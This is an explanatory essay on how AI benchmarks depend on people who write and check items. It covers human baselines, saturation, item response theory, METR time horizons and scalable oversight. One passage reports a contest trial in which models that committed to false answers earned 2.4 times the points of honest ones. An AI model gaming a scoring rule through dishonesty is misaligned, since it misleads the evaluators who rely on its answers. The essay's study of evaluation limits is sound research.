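# Measuring AI beyond human level when people must write and check the tests

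## Where people enter an AI benchmark

An AI benchmark is a standardised test that consists of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring an AI system's responses. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress. Developers publish the scores when they release a new model, and buyers and policymakers use them. Most of today's benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text and respond in words or computer code. An item is one task in a benchmark, together with whatever a marker needs to score a response.

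*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. One of the high-school mathematics questions is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", and the options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. Somebody wrote that question and presumably included 75 to catch anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends. Graduate and undergraduate students then collected it and the other MMLU questions by hand from free sources online, including practice papers for university and medical licensing exams.

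Somebody also had to work out that the answer is 76 and record option B. The answer key consists of these stored correct answers, or tests derived from them. To score a system, the researchers show it the question and the options, read off the probability it gives to each of the four letters, and take the most likely letter as its response. If that letter is B, they mark the response correct, however the system reached it. They repeat this for 14,079 test questions and report the percentage correct, so the question about the list changes the final score by about 0.007 of a percentage point. Random guessing scores 25% on average. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, scored 43.9%.

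People had to write that question and establish its answer. When a response is too open-ended to check against an answer key, a person also has to read and judge it.

School-style word problems show the writing job at its simplest. For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic stories, annotators made up the problems from scratch, starting from a varied set of prompts. Anyone able to write such a problem can also solve it, so writing and answering are almost one act. Not every benchmark starts with a blank page, though. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. The creators had handcrafted new items in 43.3% of them, reused items from older benchmarks in 42.6%, and drawn on human exams and other existing material in 38.2%. In 31.2% a language model had generated some of the data. (The categories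 overlap.)

Reading-comprehension tests collect answers separately from questions. In SQuAD, crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia articles. To produce the answers, workers saw a question with the relevant paragraphs and marked the shortest stretch of text that answered it, at a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*). SQuAD's creators gathered at least three such answers for every test question. The correct answers in SQuAD are therefore a record of what a few people marked fairly quickly. Some other tasks have no single right answer, so a person writes a reference, such as a translation or a working program, and the scorer compares a system's output with it.

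When AI output is long and open-ended, people often enter at the end, to judge the finished work. *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026) is about AI-written reports that help a shopper choose among products. Its human evaluators read reports from several systems, with the names removed and the order shuffled, and scored each report on six dimensions using written descriptions of each score. They could also see which product the shopper had bought, and used it as the reference for scoring accuracy.

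People have contributed to published benchmarks mainly through the test items and answer keys, and judging responses is the rarest of their three roles. Bean and colleagues found that 13.0% of the benchmarks they sampled used human ratings, and 1.8% used only human ratings. By comparison, 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer, and 17.1% used a language model as a judge.

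### What counts as human level

About a third of the benchmarks in that review came with a human score for comparison. Human level is the performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions, and it can vary widely depending on both.

Human level on MMLU depends on which people are used as the baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues recruited workers with no special training on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who got 34.5% of the questions right, and estimated that experts would get 89.8%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which is above the first baseline but less than half of the second. The researchers based the expert estimate on the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile on each underlying exam (around 87% for medical licensing) and made educated guesses where no such score was available. Hardly anyone is at the 95th percentile in medicine, law and physics at once, so 89.8% represents a panel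 of specialists, each answering in their own field.

"Human level" can refer to at least four groups of people. One is typical adults. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The system's result would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the full breadth of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a slightly higher bar, the "well-educated adult".

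Experts are another group, and they score far higher than other people on specialised material. GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) reports that specialists in the relevant field got 65% of it right, against 34% for skilled outsiders with unrestricted internet access. On the benchmark's harder "Diamond" selection, experts average about 70% and leading models had already reached 85–88%, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). Romero and colleagues also complain that AI researchers tend to test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers, and then call the result human performance.

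A benchmark can also compare an AI with the best individual human. Chess has long worked this way. IBM's Deep Blue became famous by playing the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a test against a representative sample of adults would have drawn far less attention. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale also extends to the best individual. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version with levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a top level for systems that outperform every human.

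Outperforming every individual human is a lower bar than outperforming humans working together. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system that exceeds large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough picture, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. No benchmark has a baseline like that. The closest substitute is probably an open research problem that a whole field has tried and failed to solve.

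The conditions people work under matter as much as who is in the group, and they have become harder to define now that people work with AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build AI agents for business users, two people attempted each task as a comparison. They had a soft limit of four hours and could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model they were being compared with. On most tasks the stronger of the two people beat the model working alone, but a person with only a text editor might have done much worse. Genewein and colleagues point out that if any tool is allowed, people could match a superintelligence by first building one, so they limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. A more practical response is to disclose the conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities,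 requires developers who cite a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how their conditions differed from the AI's.

Such standards exist partly because earlier practice was poor. By 2023 the best systems had outscored the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, then a leading test of English understanding, and some researchers were calling the results superhuman. Declerck and colleagues examined how the human baselines had been produced. On BoolQ, a task of yes-or-no questions, people had answered 100 of the 3,245 test items, while the systems had answered all of them. People working on another task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. The answer keys also contained plain mistakes. One reading question's key marked "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong. Declerck and colleagues also had 25 people at a conference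 in Copenhagen redo six items from a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On one item, 18 of the 25 disagreed with the key.

A faulty answer key lowers people's scores more than machines' scores, because a system trained on similar data can learn the key's patterns, including its errors, and a careful reader cannot. Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had good evidence that those systems were superhuman, and that nobody could claim the opposite either.

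Systems have advanced far beyond those studied in the 2023 critique. ChatGPT, new at the time, scored 58% on a SuperGLUE task where the human baseline was 100%. Three years later, Genewein and colleagues list AI results that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow (finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes problem), a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Small samples and bad pay in human baselines can't explain these results. The part of the critique that still holds is its advice to find out who the humans were and what they were given before believing any comparison with them.

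### Saturation, and what else can spoil a score

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the strongest systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds that the scores must also be close to the highest level the test appears to allow. If the leading systems have similar scores below that level, the paper calls it stagnation, because a better system may still score clearly higher. By the paper's measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

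A test may not saturate until years after AI systems reach human level on it. GPT-3 outscored MMLU's crowdworkers in 2020, but the test continued to distinguish between systems as the best scores rose to around 90% by late 2024. It became less able to do so only as scores neared the top. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models now score above 90% and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, though developers may also drop a test for reasons other than saturation. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that two systems that both score 99% may still differ in ability if the test cannot discriminate among high performers.

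A score can also be wrong for other reasons, two of which are easy to confuse with the limits of the people who write and check the test.

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the text used to train the next model, which may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. This is usually called contamination. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy in physics was 65% on publicly available questions and 26% on newly generated ones. Part of that gap may come from the new questions being harder, but memorisation is a likely cause. Writing new questions and keeping them private prevents contamination, but it does not appear to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although they looked at only four private ones.

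A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score supports the claim that people draw from it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score is weak evidence of skill at calculating with larger ones. Burden gives the example of a dog taking an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read, and its score is weak evidence of how intelligent dogs are. The remedy for this problem is to choose better tasks and to show that success on them goes along with success at the real thing. Only about half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any argument that they measured what they were supposed to.

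Even if a team keeps a mathematics test off the internet and shows convincingly that it measures only mathematical ability, the test is still limited by what people can write and check. The team had to think of every question and be sure of every answer. When a system gets them all right, the team will want harder questions, and it will need people who can write them and who know, or can find out, the answers.

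## The argument that human-made tests stop at human level

The difficulty facing such a team can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. To measure ability above some level, a benchmark needs items that separate systems above that level.
2. An item counts only if it is well posed and there is a way to establish its answer, or the quality of a response.
3. In the usual design, people write the items and establish the answers.
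4. People cannot reliably write or check items harder than the ones they can solve.

If all four hold, a benchmark of the usual design cannot measure ability above the level of the people who make it. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that only items too hard for people to solve can separate systems above human level. The conclusion applies only to the usual way of making tests, so it leaves open whether another kind of test could do better.

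Test-makers can raise the ceiling for a while by recruiting better people. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematics benchmarks moved in about five years from the school arithmetic of GSM8K, through competition and Olympiad problems, to FrontierMath, whose research-level problems can take an expert days. There is nobody better to recruit after research mathematicians, so the argument is strongest when "human level" means the best that people can do together.

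### Grandmasters grading chess programs

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines researchers in 1970 who want to track the progress of chess programs. The program Mac Hack VI already plays decently and wins some tournaments, but it cannot compete with grandmasters. The researchers ask grandmasters to grade moves, then check how often each program finds the best move or at least avoids a blunder.

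This method would have worked for decades. While the programs were weaker than the graders, grandmasters could have seen most of their mistakes, and ranking the programs by grade would have roughly matched ranking them by strength. The method would have started to fail in the late 1990s, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. About ten years later, all the chess engines were better than the best humans, and by then, Manheim writes, human ratings would have been meaningless.

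Suppose the test has 100 positions, and the grandmasters' preferred move is the best one in 90 of them. A weak program that agrees with the grandmasters half the time scores 50, and its score will rise for years as it improves. Near the top of the test, though, getting better at chess lowers the score. A program that copies the grandmasters exactly scores 100, while a perfect program scores 90 because it plays a better move in the other ten positions and loses those marks.

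A grandmaster marks a move as an error when they can see no good reason for it, whether there is none or it lies further ahead than they can calculate. People no longer assume that a chess engine is wrong when a top player dislikes its move, but their confidence in engines comes from games between engines, where the rules decide who won.

Medicine often has no such referee. Manheim describes a system that detects a cancer on a scan before any human could see it. The detection counts as a false alarm if the system is scored against the doctors' labels. The patient may develop a diagnosable cancer a year later, but somebody has to go back and check the earlier result to learn that the system was right. Treatment recommendations are harder to check. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it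 would have worked.

Burden divides the cases in a similar way. Go has clear rules for who has won and Atari games produce a score automatically, so researchers can evaluate a superhuman player of either. To evaluate a system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms, they need experts to create the test data. Burden is most concerned with tasks where no human can accurately verify a solution or where verification costs too much. In 2024 he found no entirely satisfactory approach for evaluating systems that outperform humanity's collective efforts. One approach is to check whether a system's answers contradict one another, but a system can be consistently wrong. Another, called sandwiching, is to study a system that is more capable than its evaluators but less capable than a group of experts. This is useful practice for supervising stronger systems, but it requires a group of experts who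 are still more capable than the system.

Manheim's example assumes that the graders see only the move. If an engine also showed the moves it predicted would follow, a grandmaster might see the point of the move and change the mark. How often that happens, in chess or in other fields, matters a great deal for premise 4.

### The post-comprehension regime

Marro and colleagues define the "post-comprehension regime" as a situation in which current benchmarking methods can no longer measure any significant improvement in the leading language models. They list four conditions, at least one of which holds in that regime. Each corresponds to a part of the argument above.

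- People cannot reliably produce questions at the frontier. This is the half of premise 4 about writing items.
- Correct answers are unavailable, because even when a model proposes one, people cannot practically verify it. This is the half of premise 4 about checking, applied to the answer key, and it leaves the requirement in premise 2 unmet.
- People cannot evaluate a whole response, such as a 50-page proof. This is also about checking, but the trouble comes when somebody has to mark the response.
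- Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a real challenge from an ambiguous or badly posed question. This affects premises 1 and 2 together. If every system fails an item, it may be too hard for all of them, or it may be broken.

The last condition already causes problems. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) audits tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer and examines those that every agent failed. It recommends that benchmark makers publish evidence before they treat such a failure as a limit of ability, including a working reference solution, a check that doing nothing fails the task, and proof that the marking program is sound. These demands are sensible, but a working reference solution is likely to be missing when no person can do the task.

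Marro and colleagues expect all four conditions to become more common as models improve. Mathematicians reportedly needed months to write a few hundred FrontierMath problems, and only a limited number of people can write them. Making problems longer or more complicated often adds ambiguity faster than it adds real difficulty. Calculators, search engines and AI assistants extend what a person can check, but the person still has to operate the tool, interpret its output and trust it.

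They also doubt formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof written in a precise language. They rightly note that many tasks are hard to write in that form, and that the formal statement may fail to capture what people meant. They further object that a long proof written by an AI forces people to trust the AI they are trying to evaluate, but this seems too strong. The checking program accepts or rejects each step regardless of who wrote it, so people need to trust only the program and the statement being proved.

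The paper also describes the shift as already under way. But its own figures suggest that, at least in mathematics, the usual design was still somewhat useful in December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 40.7% on FrontierMath's first three tiers and 31.3% on the fourth that month, so models still had plenty of room to improve on a test written by people.

### Where the premises are open to challenge

Premise 1 is close to a definition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines an item's discrimination power as how well it distinguishes between test-takers, typically because its difficulty lies between their abilities. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on safety, security and privacy, measures this as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of systems that solve the item. The result is 0.25 when half of them solve it and zero when all or none do.

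The argument's weak point is its unstated link, because systems can also differ on questions that aren't difficult. The research institute Epoch AI gives examples in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). In May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one GSM8K question (a trick question, probably unintentionally, that people also get wrong), and some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. People can easily write questions like these, which may separate systems that are far beyond human level at other things. But they mostly measure carelessness and provide little information about the hardest problem a system can solve.

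*How to Measure Intelligence Beyond Human Scale?* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) warns against questions like "What number am I thinking of?", which defeats nearly everybody but measures nothing of interest. Such questions show the case for premise 2. Yet the paper also proposes a contest that drops this premise and doesn't need established answers. A model earns points for questions that split the opinions of other models, even if the questions have no definite answer. This rewarded dishonesty in the paper's trial, where models that committed to a false answer earned 2.4 times as many points for their questions as honest models did.

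Premise 3 describes a habit that test-makers can change, because people don't have to supply the answers. Epoch AI has a collection of unsolved mathematical problems for which a program can evaluate any proposed solution, so the people who pose the problems don't need to know the answers. Chess engines can also be tested without an answer key, by having them play each other.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is false as a general claim. Hernández-Orallo (2026) begins *Artificiality's First Exam* by observing that we can all think of questions we cannot solve but whose answers we can verify. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which may be very hard to find but are easy to check.

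People can do some checking even when nobody can recognise the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the fact that experts specialise ever more narrowly. A cardiologist faced with a case that crosses several fields may not know the correct diagnosis but may be sure that one of the options is wrong. With enough such judgements, researchers can estimate a system's accuracy without an answer key, because a system that often chooses options the experts ruled out must often be wrong. The method still needs experts to be right about what they rule out, and in Manheim's treatment example the doctors would confidently rule out the best drug.

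Han and colleagues hold that, for open-ended work, a judge must be at least as capable as the systems being judged, which is close to premise 4. The premise is much more plausible there than for factoring a number. So the whole argument holds in some fields and not in others, depending on whether people can set and check tasks that they could not have done themselves.

### Does the scale have to be human?

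In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gives a different reason for keeping tests close to people. He argues that a human frame of reference is "necessary" because intelligence can only be measured over a stated range of tasks, and tasks relevant to humans are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present.

Chollet compares general intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but even the fittest person is helpless on the surface of Venus. He thinks the human mind is specialised in the same way. People can quickly find a nearly optimal short route through a few points on a map, but when the goal is the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule based on going to the farthest point. Intelligence tests don't reveal this specialisation because their makers include only tasks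 that humans can perform, and validate the results against things that humans value, such as success at school.

Chollet restricts which tasks belong in a test, but he accepts that a system could generalise better than people do over the same range of tasks, or could cover a wider range. A task can also matter to people even though none of them can do it, such as curing an untreatable disease. Someone could therefore accept his restriction in full and still want to measure ability far above human level.

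Chollet was arguing against researchers who want a single scale for every kind of mind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had defined intelligence as success at achieving goals across a wide range of environments. In principle, this is measured by adding up an agent's results over infinitely many environments, weighted by a formula from the mathematics of complexity. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, point out that this definition can't be used as a test because it would take infinite time. They want a practical version, in which the examiner defines a task in computational terms, then adapts its presentation to a person, an animal or a machine.

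One argument against human-centred testing is that it underestimates unfamiliar minds. Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, is one example. Others assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. The task of communicating had not changed, but somebody had found an interface that suited her.

However, an early trial of a universal test gave Chollet's side some support. Researchers gave the same exercises to humans and to fairly simple learning programs, and the humans did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They were surely right, but they could only conclude this because they already believed that humans were more intelligent, so a scale designed to be independent of people still had to be checked against human judgement.

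Romero and colleagues offer a compromise. They note that many scales rest on consensus and begin from familiar reference points, as temperature scales did with freezing and boiling water. A thermometer marked this way can still measure an oven's temperature if a degree means the same thing above the boiling point as below it. For intelligence, the hard part is finding a unit that keeps its meaning above human level.

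Hernández-Orallo's 2026 test is an attempt to supply one. Each item is a sequence to continue, such as the first letters of the chemical elements in order. To rate its difficulty, the method searches for the cheapest hint that lets a small language model continue the sequence correctly, and then calculates

difficulty in bits = −log₂(probability of the hint, given the sequence) + log₂(number of tokens processed).

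Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If the model gives the hint a probability of 1 in 1,024 and needs 4,096 tokens, the item's difficulty is 10 + 12 = 22 bits. Each additional bit doubles the estimated effort of searching for the solution, so the unit does not depend on human scores.

On the 51 items that passed every check with the main reference model, twelve AI systems succeeded less often as the rated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. For GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of them, the fitted success rate drops below one third at about 190 bits, while the hardest item is at 380. The test therefore has room to measure stronger systems, although Hernández-Orallo describes the items in that range as sparse. He also acknowledges a bias towards human language, and towards Western culture in particular. The model that rates the items learned from human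 writing, so it will rate a pattern as easy if people often write about it, and may rate one as hard if people have never described it, even if another kind of mind would find it simple.

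## What a test can say about a system that has outgrown it

A scale of difficulty is useful only if an item's place on it predicts who will solve the item. Psychologists who design exams connect the two with item response theory, and AI researchers have borrowed it. The simplest version gives every test-taker one number, called ability, and every item one number, called difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

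P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each unit of ability above the difficulty multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so two units give odds of about 7 to 1 (88%) and four units give about 55 to 1 (98%). The chance of success plotted against ability is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

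The score measures a system's ability fairly precisely where the curve is steep, because a slightly better system solves noticeably more items there, but not where the curve is flat and even a much better system solves hardly any more. Statisticians express this as an item's information, P(1 − P), the same formula that *SSP-Bench* applies to the fraction of systems that solve an item. The standard error, which is roughly how far the estimated ability is likely to be from the true one, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items.

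### Two hundred items that are too easy

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, all of difficulty 2, and a correct answer key. A system with ability 4 will score about 88%, with a standard error of about 0.22 on its estimated ability. At ability 6, the expected score is 98% and the standard error is 0.53. At ability 8, they are 99.8% and 1.4. The expected score rises by about ten points between abilities 4 and 6, but by less than two between 6 and 8.

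A system with ability 8 also has about a 61% chance of a perfect score. Such a score sets a lower limit of about 6.2 on the system's ability, because a weaker system would get one less than 5% of the time. The score doesn't limit how high the ability could be, since abilities of 9, 12 and 40 are all consistent with it.

Adding more items of the same kind improves precision slowly. The test would need about 8,500 of them to measure ability 8 as precisely as 200 measure ability 4. Harder items are far more efficient, but people have to write them. A set of 200 items of difficulty 8 would reduce the standard error at ability 8 to 0.14.

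Now suppose that 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, through carelessness or because the experts were mistaken. A system that responds correctly to those ten items loses the marks. (The figures below assume that a system's own mistakes never happen to match a wrong key.)

| True ability | Score with a correct key | Standard error of ability | Score with 5% of the key wrong | Ability inferred by someone who trusts the key |
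|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88.1% | 0.22 | 83.7% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 98.2% | 0.53 | 93.3% | 4.6 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 1.42 | 94.8% | 4.9 |

The systems at abilities 6 and 8 now score 1.5 points apart. If we treat the 200 items as a random draw from a larger pool, the weaker system's score alone has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Giving both systems the same items removes some of that noise but doesn't raise the ceiling. A system that never made a mistake would score 95%, and someone who trusted the key would estimate its ability at 4.9, the same estimate they would give the system at 8. Adding items doesn't raise the ceiling if 5% of the new keys are also wrong.

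Leading models seem to have outgrown MMLU. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which makes it practically impossible to score much above 93% honestly. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences that small could be noise.

### How far to trust the count of saturated benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues used a similar calculation to find that 29 of 60 benchmarks are highly saturated. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap to get R, then define a saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when noise could explain the whole gap and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than the noise. They call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or more.

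The formula unusually uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, because the 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors. If the best and fifth-best systems on the 200-item test had abilities 8 and 6, the index would be 0.84 with a correct key and 0.97 with the faulty one. With the full item count, the 0.84 would drop to 0.09, which counts as low saturation. In the paper's own check, switching to the full count barely changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92) but left only 18% of them in the same category. The ranking therefore deserves more trust than the figure of 29.

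A benchmark's age and number of items had the most consistent links with saturation among the features that Akhtar and colleagues tested. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, although a trend this weak could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests were equally saturated. Tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, which fits the idea that harder items delay saturation.

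### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

The extrapolation problem is the difficulty of inferring ability above human level from test items that people could write and check. An early form of it affects what is probably the best-known chart of AI progress, made by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, which puts a two-second task and an eight-hour task on one scale. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon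 measures difficulty and doesn't show how long the model can work by itself. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

How long a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a machine. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it solved tasks of about that length half the time on average. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

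To place a model on this scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running short of them. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. Lee reports that METR's central estimate for it is 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so the upper end of that interval comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from results on tasks of that length.

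Single tasks and small decisions began to affect the estimates substantially. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, as he remembered it, to something like 8 or 20. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public would lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. The human times are uncertain too. METR suggests that allowing for this might cut the horizons of the leading models by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

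In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours. METR posted a notice on the page the same day it added the model: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming someone could take the time off work. A more useful extension would be to add 50 tasks of 32 hours each and have two people complete every one. Those 3,200 hours of work would cost $160,000 at the minimum rate, but specialists often charge much more and failed attempts don't yield a completion time, so the full cost could easily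 pass a million dollars. The work also takes months, and by the time the new tasks are ready, the next generation of models may already be able to do them.

METR has extended the scale anyway. Its November 2026 update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new collection includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The collection also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.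 These tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but METR's staff have to judge the designs, so the method will work only while they can recognise a good one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to how people use the chart, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. METR's measurements of its own tasks could still be sound, since METR describes those tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. But the gap does show that extrapolating from tidy tasks can mislead people about both longer tasks and messier ones.

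### Why safety decisions need an upper bound

For many purposes, a lower limit on a model's ability is enough. If Claude Opus 4.6 can complete at least five hours' worth of programming half the time, an employer knows that it is worth trying. Safety decisions often need a trustworthy upper limit instead, because a developer who wants to release a model without its strictest safeguards has to argue that the model cannot do certain dangerous things. A failed test can support that argument, but a perfect score only sets a lower limit on what the model can do.

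Anthropic's safety policy has levels that call for stronger protections as models become more capable. Anthropic could use its tests to show that earlier models were below the next level, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no. They may well have been right, but their opinions are weaker evidence than a model failing a well-designed test, and outsiders have less reason to accept them.

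### Joining many tests into one scale

One way to lengthen a scale is to join tests of different difficulty, as a surveyor measures a long distance in sections. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their formula is close to the one above, with a whole benchmark in the place of an item:

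expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope reflects how varied a benchmark's items are. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

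Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on these tests, so most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve near zero, where a very hard test and an extremely hard one produce almost the same results. The curve is also flat near the maximum, so if a future model scored close to the maximum on every benchmark in the collection, its results would be almost the same as those of an even stronger model. Joining the tests makes the scale longer than that of any single test, but it doesn't add any item harder than the hardest one already in the collection.

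To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues matched them to METR's results, which gave

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's figure of 137. Because the horizon grows exponentially with capability, a small error in capability produces a large error in the horizon. An extra 0.1 units of capability adds about 45% to the horizon, and a whole unit multiplies it by 40.

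A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. A high place on the scale doesn't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that lead the index Epoch AI builds with this method.

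People still rely on such indices for important judgements. In November 2026 METR, which had access to internal data, reported on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (range 1.5 to 2.8) on the index that Anthropic uses. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement. Epoch AI gives a similar caveat about its own evidence of acceleration, which comes mostly from programming and mathematics.

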